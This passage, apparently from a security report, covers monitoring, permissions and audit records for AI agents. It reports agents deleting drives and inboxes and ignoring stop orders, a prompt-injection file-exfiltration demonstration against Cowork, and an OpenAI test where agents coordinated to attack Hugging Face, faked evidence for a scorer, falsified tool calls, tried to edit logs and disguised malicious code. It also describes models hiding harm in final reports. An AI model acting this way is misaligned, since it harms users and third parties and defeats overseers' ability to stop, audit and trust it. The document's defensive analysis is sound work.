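| 50% | 0.001% | 30 | 33% |

A monitor that misses half the harmful actions but rarely raises a false alarm gives analysts a list they can work through. It also leaves ten harmful actions a day unreported.

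Real error rates may well be worse than those in the example. At the rates Anthropic published for auto mode (0.4% false alarms and 17% misses), the same company would get about 17 true alerts and 8,000 false ones.

Defender reduces analysts' work by grouping related alerts into incidents, so fifty alerts from one agent may take little longer to review than a single alert. A second check can also remove many of the false alarms, and this is roughly the purpose of Perception's alert-sorting agent. If that agent dismissed 99% of the 2,000 false alarms and 5% of the true alerts, analysts would be left with about 20 false alarms and 18 true alerts. The improvement could be smaller if both checks rely on similar models, because they may be wrong about the same actions.

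The arithmetic looks different if the software blocks actions without waiting for an analyst. If the 2,000,000 actions come from the agents of 10,000 employees, at 200 actions per employee, then 2,000 wrong blocks a day would affect each employee about once a working week on average, and often the agent could find another way to do the task. Most people could probably tolerate that, as long as the wrong blocks didn't fall mainly on a few of them, such as the developers whose normal work looks most like an attack.

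## Incidents in which agents did harm with permissions they had been given

Security software looks mainly for attacks, but most of the reported harm from agents has involved no attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Most were researchers' demonstrations or tests by AI companies, but 72 caused real harm, 62 of them without an attacker. The most common harm was lost data (32 of the 72). The most common cause was a "wrong target", meaning the agent acted on the wrong folder, database or recipient.

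### Antigravity and the D: drive

In late 2025, a photographer in Greece known publicly as Tassos M was using Google's AI programming tool Antigravity to build an app for sorting photos. According to Windows Central, he needed to restart the app's server and first asked the agent to clear its cache (a store of temporary files).

Antigravity was in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. The agent ran a Windows command that deletes a folder and its contents. The command targeted the whole D: drive instead of the cache folder, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*. It included an option that turns off Windows' confirmation prompt, and files deleted this way don't go to the Recycle Bin.

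Tassos noticed almost immediately and asked the agent whether he had ever given it permission to delete the drive. He largely failed to recover the files, but he had copies of most of them on another drive. In a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, he accepted part of the blame but said Google was also at fault for building a system with "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands".

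Google told The Register that it was investigating, according to Audience Intelligence's *Clear the cache*. It is unclear what the company changed. In July 2026, someone reported on Google's forum, in *CRITICAL BUG*, that Antigravity had erased the C: drive of a Windows laptop, but the report is unverified.

### OpenClaw and the inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works at Meta on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her email. It had gained her trust by handling a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She told it to confirm with her before acting, but it started deleting emails from her real inbox without asking.

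A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue said her instruction was lost in this step, according to AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*.

She noticed the deletions as they were happening and repeatedly told the agent to stop, but it continued. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended the program there. Wang and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails. It is unclear whether she recovered them or what OpenClaw's developers changed in response.

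Yue's rule existed only in the conversation. Compaction wouldn't have affected it if the harness had stored "ask before deleting" as a setting and checked each tool call against it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 28 of the 290 reports also involved an instruction that had dropped out of the model's context. A better model alone can't solve this, because no model can follow an instruction that is no longer in its context.

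### Cowork and the permitted server

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrated how an attacker could use the agent to steal files. This was a test by researchers, not a theft from a real user.

In a demonstration of an attack on Anthropic's Cowork, the agent had access to a folder, and one of the files it read contained a prompt injection. Cowork ran in a virtual machine that could contact only a short list of servers, so it couldn't upload anything to the attacker's server. But Anthropic's server was on the list, and the agent uploaded the user's files there, into the attacker's Anthropic account. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, notes that the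 upload required no further approval from the user. A real victim would probably not have noticed it.

The underlying weakness was known before Cowork existed, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and promised an update. InfoQ (2026) describes the eventual fix as a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only the access token issued for that session, so the agent can still reach Anthropic's server but can't use an attacker's credentials there.

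### A malicious update that security software stopped

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that developers use to connect programs to language models. Both contained code that steals passwords and access keys. On one Mac, Claude Code was running with all permission prompts off and updated LiteLLM to one of them. SentinelOne, whose endpoint security software was on the computer, said that nobody reviewed the update and that there was no visible sign of trouble before the malicious code ran.

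SentinelOne's software killed a Python process after detecting that it was decoding and running hidden code. Paganini (2026) reports in *SentinelOne autonomous detection blocks trojaned LiteLLM triggered by Claude Code* that the software also traced the chain of programs back to Claude Code. Red Sky Alliance gives the time as under 44 seconds.

This is the best outcome of the four cases, but the evidence comes from SentinelOne, which sells the software. A program can read a few password files and send them away in far less than 44 seconds, so the claim that the software prevented any theft depends on SentinelOne's own analysis. The software detected hidden code, which is suspicious whether a person or an agent installs it, so its success doesn't suggest that it would have stopped Antigravity from deleting a drive.

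Claude Code's auto mode might not have helped. Updating a package is routine, so a classifier with no information about the compromise would probably have allowed the update.

### What each control would have done

| | Antigravity | OpenClaw | Cowork | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a central policy have refused the action? | Yes, if it confined the agent to the project folder | Only if it denied the agent the right to delete email | No, because the list of permitted servers included Anthropic's | Only if it blocked newly published packages |
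| Had the user consented? | To commands in general | To email access, on condition that the agent asked first | To the folder, but not to the upload | To everything |
| Would a log have shown it? | Yes, if it recorded commands | Only a log kept by the agent or the mail provider | A network log would show a connection to Anthropic, as usual | Yes, and it did |
| Would security software have raised an alarm in time? | Probably not | No | Probably not at the time | Yes, according to SentinelOne |

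The Antigravity case has the simplest remedy, because limiting which folders an agent can access works even if nobody spots the mistake. But Microsoft released its execution containers only in 2026, and Tassos was a home user with no administrator to set a policy. The central policies for Windows' registry of agent tools wouldn't have helped him either, since the agent used a plain command rather than a registered connector.

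For Cowork, the answer on security software might be different today on a computer where Defender's runtime protection covers the agent.

All four users had agreed to something, but none had agreed to the harmful act. A more specific permission prompt doesn't always prevent this. In February 2026, Nick Davidov, an investor in San Francisco, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. It requested permission to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photos, according to The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*. By the agent's own account, quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, its script had mistaken the folder for an empty one. The prompt was clear and Davidov's answer was reasonable, but both concerned only the temporary files.

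### Harmless steps with a harmful result

In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script that would clean up the temporary files his agents left behind. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes what happened next:

1. Claude wrote the script and decided to have it reviewed for safety.
2. To test a safeguard, it checked whether the script would recognise the home directory, the folder containing a user's files, as something it must not delete. The script did.
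3. Claude cleaned up after the test. The test and the cleanup used the same variable name, so the cleanup deleted the home directory.

A careful programmer would take all of these steps, and someone reviewing them one at a time could easily have approved each. The danger came from a name that two of the steps shared. Guillemot stopped the process too late, but he rebuilt most of his data from other records.

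Attackers can exploit the same gap. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened one, it could contact an outside website and leak links to the user's files, even though nobody else had received the message. Because the user performs the last step, a log might not show that the agent was involved.

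Wang and colleagues tested which defences prevent harm like this. They rebuilt 96 of the reported incidents as offline simulations and tested agents based on five current models in them. They also ran about half of the simulations with defences taken from the original reports or from vendors' fixes. In some of these, they then changed the harmful action to get around the defence. The totals below combine the five models.

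| Defence | Sessions with harm | After the researchers adapted the action |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or warning labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Fixed checks on tool calls, such as lists of permitted actions | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Fixed checks did well until the same action appeared in another form, a weakness shared by filters that look for particular commands. Confirmation appeared to work perfectly with a simulated user who never got tired and approved only what the task had asked for, but real people approve most permission prompts. With one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, confirmation also reduced the share of completed tasks from 40% to 26%.

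Another approach is to warn the agent. In the incidents that the models repeated most often, Wang and colleagues added a note to each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would erase the live database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. The warning helped the other four models less, and they still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions. With an unrelated note of the same length, the five models caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. Such a warning requires someone, or some software, to know about the hazard beforehand.

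### Harm that happens off the computer

InfoQ concludes from the Cowork leak that permission to contact a server gives access to everything the server can do. Anthropic's server ran the model but also stored files for anyone with an account. As with the mail provider in the invoice errand, a list of permitted addresses can't allow one use and block the other, so another control has to check which account the agent is using or who will receive the data.

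Other agents use the computer only to send commands to remote systems. Wang and colleagues include a case in which Claude Code used Terraform, a tool for creating and deleting cloud servers, to run `terraform destroy` and removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club. Software on the developer's machine could have recorded a program starting and contacting a cloud provider, while the deletion took place in a data centre. The command would give an analyst a strong hint, but many cloud services also accept deletions through an ordinary encrypted web request.

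Stopping an agent may not undo what it has already done on other systems. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of user reports, includes one about an OpenClaw agent that published malicious packages to NPM, a public library of code. The agent kept going after the user told it to stop, and the user couldn't remove the packages because the agent had caused problems with two-factor sign-in. The account comes from a social media post, so it is weaker evidence than the four main cases.

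Agents increasingly run on remote servers instead of the user's computer. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), Cowork's commands have run on Anthropic's servers by default since July 2026, although existing desktop installations can still run them locally. This protects the user's computer, because a remote agent can't erase a drive that isn't connected to it. But operating-system hooks, execution containers and endpoint security software on the computer can't check the remote commands, so the user or the company has to rely on the controls and records that Anthropic provides.

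Browsing creates a similar blind spot. *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* (Borah, 2026) points out that Cowork browses with the employee's signed-in sessions. If Cowork places an order or deletes something in such a session, the website would normally record the action as the employee's.

### Seconds to do harm, minutes to respond

In September 2026, a developer asked a coding agent to repair software using copies of his files and to leave the originals alone. The copies contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the originals. When the agent deleted an old copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed 48,218 original files in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*.

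That is more than 400 files a second. If the developer had been watching and had taken 30 seconds to notice the problem and stop the agent, he would still have lost at least 12,000 files. In another incident, a Cursor agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

Yue's agent acted slowly enough for a person to intervene. She could see and understand what it was doing, but she lacked the third part of oversight, the ability to stop it, until she reached the Mac mini. A stop button that she could use from anywhere, and that ended the program instead of sending the model another message to interpret, would have saved some of her emails.

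For most deletions, being able to reverse the damage matters more than reacting quickly. Davidov recovered the photos because Apple keeps files deleted from iCloud for 30 days. In November 2026, an agent renumbering pages deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, who got them back through Dropbox (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). Both services worked because they kept copies that the agent didn't delete, though neither was designed as a control on agents. The developer with the junctions had no such copy, because the deletion also destroyed the stored project history that he would have used to restore his files.

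*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that 40% of the losses whose outcome was known were at least partly permanent. The paper presents YoloFS, a Linux file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. Holding changes back removes much of the pressure to catch damage quickly, but only for changes to files on the computer. Nobody can take back a leaked password, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

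### How much a few cases can prove

These four cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The reports don't include the number of tasks agents carried out without harm, which is needed to estimate a rate.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public reports. In 336 of them, an AI agent built on a generative model took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. Excluding the ten websites that supplied the most reports raised the share involving harm to 40%. The percentage depends heavily on who publishes, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or to judge how well controls work.

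The finding that 62 of 72 harmful incidents had no attacker should also be read with caution, because people are more likely to notice and post about an empty drive than a successful theft, which may leave no sign. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, among the reports where it was known whether the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately. In 8% the user never noticed, and security researchers brought those cases to light. Only 2 of Wang and colleagues' 72 incidents were prompt injections, but thefts of this kind could well be more common than that.

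Individual reports can also be wrong. Tom's Hardware blamed an agent for the loss of a finished season in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Wang and colleagues say the broadcaster's investigation found human error. They had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected. The agent apologies quoted in many news stories are also poor evidence. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

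The simulations give better support for a general claim because each was paired with a nearly identical version that lacked the suspected cause. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the cause present and in at most 1% without it. Bad luck and a few users' carelessness therefore don't fully explain the mistakes, and some current models still make them. The rates apply only to simulations of past incidents, and everyday work contains far fewer such hazards.

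Wang and colleagues also ran ten of the simulated incidents in two real products, Codex and Claude Code, three times in each product with permission prompts off. Neither product caused any harm in nine of the ten. The tenth involved iCloud placeholders, small stand-ins for files stored online. In all six attempts, the agents copied the placeholders, which contained none of the files' contents, and then deleted the originals because the copies passed the check the user had asked for.

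## Audit records as evidence: what they hold, who reads them and what the law asks

People who investigate an agent's mistake usually weren't there when it happened. Suppose the agent emailed the tax return during the invoice errand in June, and it turns up on a criminal's website in September. The user remembers asking only for a summary of some invoices. An outside investigator has to rely on whatever the computer, the agent harness and the companies behind the agent recorded in June.

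### What a stranger would need

| What the investigator needs | In the invoice errand | In the computer's event log? | Who else may have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked, and for what | "Email a summary to my accountant" | The account name, but not the request | Harness, model provider |
| Agent and model version | The release of the agent and the model that answered | The program, but not the model | Harness, model provider |
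| What the agent had read | The PDF's text, including the white line | File names at most | Harness, model provider |
| The tool call with its arguments | "Send email", the thief's address, the attachment | Usually only a program start or a connection | Harness, model provider |
| The permission relied on | The user's "always allow" from March | Partly, because the system stores its own consent records | Harness, for its own rules |
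| The result | The mail provider accepted the message | Only that data left the computer | Harness, mail provider |
| Protection against alteration | Nobody has changed the entries since June | Some, if changing the log takes administrator rights | Whoever keeps a separate copy |

The harness usually has the most complete record, but some harnesses store it in the user's folders, where the agent may be able to change it. The model provider receives most of the same text, though how long it keeps a copy depends on the contract and the user's settings.

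The records need to include the model version, which is easy to forget. A provider can replace a model on its servers without updating anything on the computer, so an investigator who repeats the errand in September may be testing a different model from the one that sent the email. The records also need a shared task number so that the investigator can match them up, but in Origin's test the field for this number in Windows' consent event was empty.

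### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented reconstruction of this kind concerns an incident at OpenAI, which didn't begin on a personal computer. In July 2026 the company was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to break into software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

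Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and worked out how the agents had behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

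OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. By matching messages to transcripts, the investigators could trace an idea from the agent that proposed it to the agents that acted on it. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face's server logs could show that a break-in occurred, but they probably could not show that motive.

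Even these records had gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the investigators estimated when each action happened and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' containers had wiped recent entries.

To find out how much the transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. An office could run the same check by picking ten emails from the mail provider's records and looking for each in the agent's log.

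The choice of records also matters, because an investigator who has to accept a company's first selection may never learn what it left out. In this case, the investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported the limits of that selection, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from agents that had used the message board. The investigators revised their account substantially using the larger set.

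Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents made some mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A person could read the transcript of a single invoice errand in minutes, but a company with thousands of agents would have the same problem as the investigators on a smaller scale.

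### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

An agent's own explanation of why it did something may be wrong, because a model has no reliable way to look up how it reached an earlier decision. If asked about the tax return, the agent might say that the accountant needed it for context. That would sound reasonable even if the real cause was the white line in the PDF.

Agents can also describe their actions misleadingly while they work. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and gave it an innocent description. When Wijk and colleagues had another agent summarise that transcript, the summary didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. They then asked a further agent to review the case, and it suggested the summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

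The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards. In the Hugging Face transcripts, agents wrote about wanting to fake evidence for the scorer and did not seem to be trying to hide it. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning. A model trained to expect grading of its reasoning might write it differently. Even honest reasoning can leave out what influenced the decision, so an investigator should check it against the documents the agent had read and the actions it took.

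### Keeping the record intact

The agents in the Hugging Face case wanted to change their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. Some found they could edit or delete logs inside their own containers but realised these weren't the master copy. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent had successfully edited its transcript afterwards, though they couldn't rule it out.

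The simplest protection is therefore to send each entry straight to a place where the agent can't write. An office can send its logs to another server. For a home user, the model provider may be the only one with a copy that the agent can't change.

Another common method makes changes detectable. The logging software computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of each entry together with the previous fingerprint, so changing one entry changes every fingerprint after it. Take three entries from the errand:

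1. The agent reads an invoice. Fingerprint 1 = H(entry 1).
2. The agent reads the tax return. Fingerprint 2 = H(fingerprint 1, entry 2).
3. The agent sends an email. Fingerprint 3 = H(fingerprint 2, entry 3).

If someone deletes the second entry, the third fingerprint no longer matches. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the fingerprints, so the latest one has to be stored somewhere else, such as on the office's server.

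Neither method helps if the entry was false from the start. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained falsified tool calls, where the call in the transcript wasn't the one that ran. The cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they acknowledge they could have missed subtler ones.

A second record from another part of the system can expose a false entry. If the harness's log contains only "read invoice" while the kernel's log shows the same process opening the tax return, one of them is wrong or incomplete. A plain system event log contains little detail, but an agent without administrator rights can't easily fake it, so it is a good check on the more detailed record.

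Copying records early also helps. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator rights on the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they couldn't rule this out either.

### The Medicare breach: 83 days before anyone told Australia

Records can also go unread. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament.

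| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 at most |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

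OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The evidence had probably existed since June, but nobody had looked at it with the right question in mind. OpenAI then took at least four more weeks to notify Services Australia, which it did by emailing an address for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

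Services Australia could have found the breach first, since the agent broke into its server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and promised to examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. OpenAI based that finding on its own records, and Services Australia would need its server logs to confirm it.

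Live monitoring can be much faster. In July, software at the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a test of OpenAI models, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. That hour starts at detection, so it doesn't include however long the agents had already been active.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the most severe, according to Fortune (2026). An office that only runs an agent does not have this duty. After a separate incident, OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting unintended behaviour by its models, as Satter reported for Reuters.

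### Who gets to read a company's records

METR took no payment for the investigation, but it had no power to demand anything from OpenAI. Its staff couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The agreed scope excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that, when drafting, they considered whether a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

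METR wants such investigations to also trace bad behaviour back to a model's training. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

Public authorities can request records from a model provider on their own initiative. In August, a group of US state attorneys general asked OpenAI for all materials on how it had discovered the July intrusion, along with any internal review, in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). A person whose agent has wrongly emailed out a tax return has far less influence over a provider, and may get only the conversation history shown in the app.

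### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU AI Act bear directly on agent records and oversight, but they apply only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

| Article | Who has to comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life |
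| 14, human oversight | Mainly the provider, through the system's design | People must be able to oversee the system in use, and to intervene or stop it |
| 26, deployers | An organisation that uses the system | Assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months |

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules.

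The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system. It lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where they must include the times of use, the database, the matching input and the people who verified the result. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests logging enough to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. For an agent, those inputs would include the white line in the PDF.

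*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs are insufficient even when they record inputs, outputs and tool calls. Many serious failures come from how people and AI systems share the work, such as when nobody is sure who should check a result. An "approved" entry in the invoice agent's log wouldn't show whether the user had opened the attachment first.

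An organisation needs similar evidence of its own oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, looks for a named reviewer with authority to act, the circumstances in which that person steps in, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It warns that an organisational chart isn't enough.

*Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". An office that uses a cloud-based agent may control only the computer's event log, while the provider has the prompts. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that providers of high-risk systems must also keep the logs they control. Keeping logs for six months would have covered the 83 days in the Medicare case.

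### Would a general-purpose agent count?

These rules usually do not cover an agent on a home or office computer, because the classification depends largely on the agent's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

- A person who uses an agent for private invoices isn't a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The agent's provider would have duties only if the system were high-risk.
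- An office that uses it to summarise ordinary invoices is a deployer, but this task isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.
- An office that uses it to rank job applicants is in a listed field. Article 26 could then apply from December 2027.

The third case is complicated if the provider never meant the agent for recruitment. Under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system can count as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*). But foreseeable misuse doesn't by itself become part of the intended purpose (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). If the provider has clearly ruled out recruitment and the office uses the agent for it anyway, Article 25 can make the office responsible as the provider.

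The draft treats agents that contribute to a shared decision as a single system, so an office can't avoid the rules by splitting the work between several agents. Having a person approve each result doesn't avoid them either, because according to Mondaq, human involvement is one of the requirements for a high-risk system and doesn't affect whether the system is high-risk.

### Standards for agent records

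Investigators will struggle if every agent maker uses different names and formats in its records. A shared standard would make it easier to combine a harness's record with the logs from Windows and a mail provider. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, has a programme on this subject called the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's standards are normally voluntary for private companies, though large customers can require them in contracts.

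On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) promised to take a larger part in that programme when it announced its own AI Transparency Initiative. It is working with more than 40 organisations on open standards to cover different models and providers. Microsoft's reason is that companies "often cannot reconstruct what happened between a request and an outcome", and cannot independently verify a model's account of its own behaviour.

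ITHome's *微软联合埃森哲、Adobe、万事达卡、沃尔沃等 40 多家组织推进 AI 标准* lists what Microsoft wants companies to be able to see, including the agent's instructions and authorisation, the model and the environment it ran in, the data and tools it used, and its actions. Microsoft also wants companies to compare the model's records with independent ones from the systems that manage identity and policy.

This covers most of what the investigator in the invoice case would need, but so far it is a plan, and the announcement gives no date for a standard. The named partners (Accenture, Adobe, KPMG, Mastercard and Volvo Cars) are mostly companies that use or advise on AI, whereas the companies that make agents and models hold the fullest records. Microsoft says it will build the results into Microsoft AI, Foundry (its platform for building AI applications) and Copilot, but doesn't mention Windows.

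### A record of the person's work

A log detailed enough to explain how the tax return was stolen would also contain the user's own words, the text of every document the agent opened and the time of each step. Over a month, it could show when the user started work and which tasks they found difficult, and it might include a letter to a doctor that happened to be in Downloads. Someone who stole the log might therefore get more information than the agent had leaked. The log would also hold information about the supplier and the accountant, who were not asked for consent.

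The employment objection is at least as serious. An employer could collect these logs for security and later use them to judge performance. Employees can't easily refuse the logging if using the agent is part of their job. Someone who expects a manager to read their requests may stop asking the agent about things they don't understand, or use a private agent that the company has no records of.

European law limits this to some extent. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, says logs about individuals are likely to be personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act. Under the AI Act, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. That duty wouldn't cover an ordinary invoice agent, but GDPR still generally requires employers to tell staff what data they collect and why.

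One option is to keep the full log on the employee's computer, where the employer can't browse it from a central screen. But an agent with the user's rights might alter the log, and it could disappear with the disk. Sending only the log's fingerprints to a server wouldn't prevent its loss, but would let the employer check later whether anyone had changed it, without having kept a copy of its contents.

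Software can also redact passwords and account numbers before it stores an entry, usually with little loss of evidence. Removing the text of documents protects people much more, but in the invoice errand it would also remove the white line, the best evidence of what went wrong.

Limiting who can read the full record seems better for serious incidents. Wijk and colleagues read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices and published only a small part of them. OpenAI wanted to protect its intellectual property, but a company could protect its staff in much the same way. It might encrypt the full log, require both a security officer and an employee representative to open it, and keep a separate record of each time they do.

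However, somebody first has to suspect an incident. Software could scan the logs and alert a person only when something looks wrong, though false alarms would then expose innocent employees' work. Deleting the full text after 30 days would also protect staff, but in a case like the Medicare breach, which took up to 54 days to come to light, the text would already be gone when investigators needed it.
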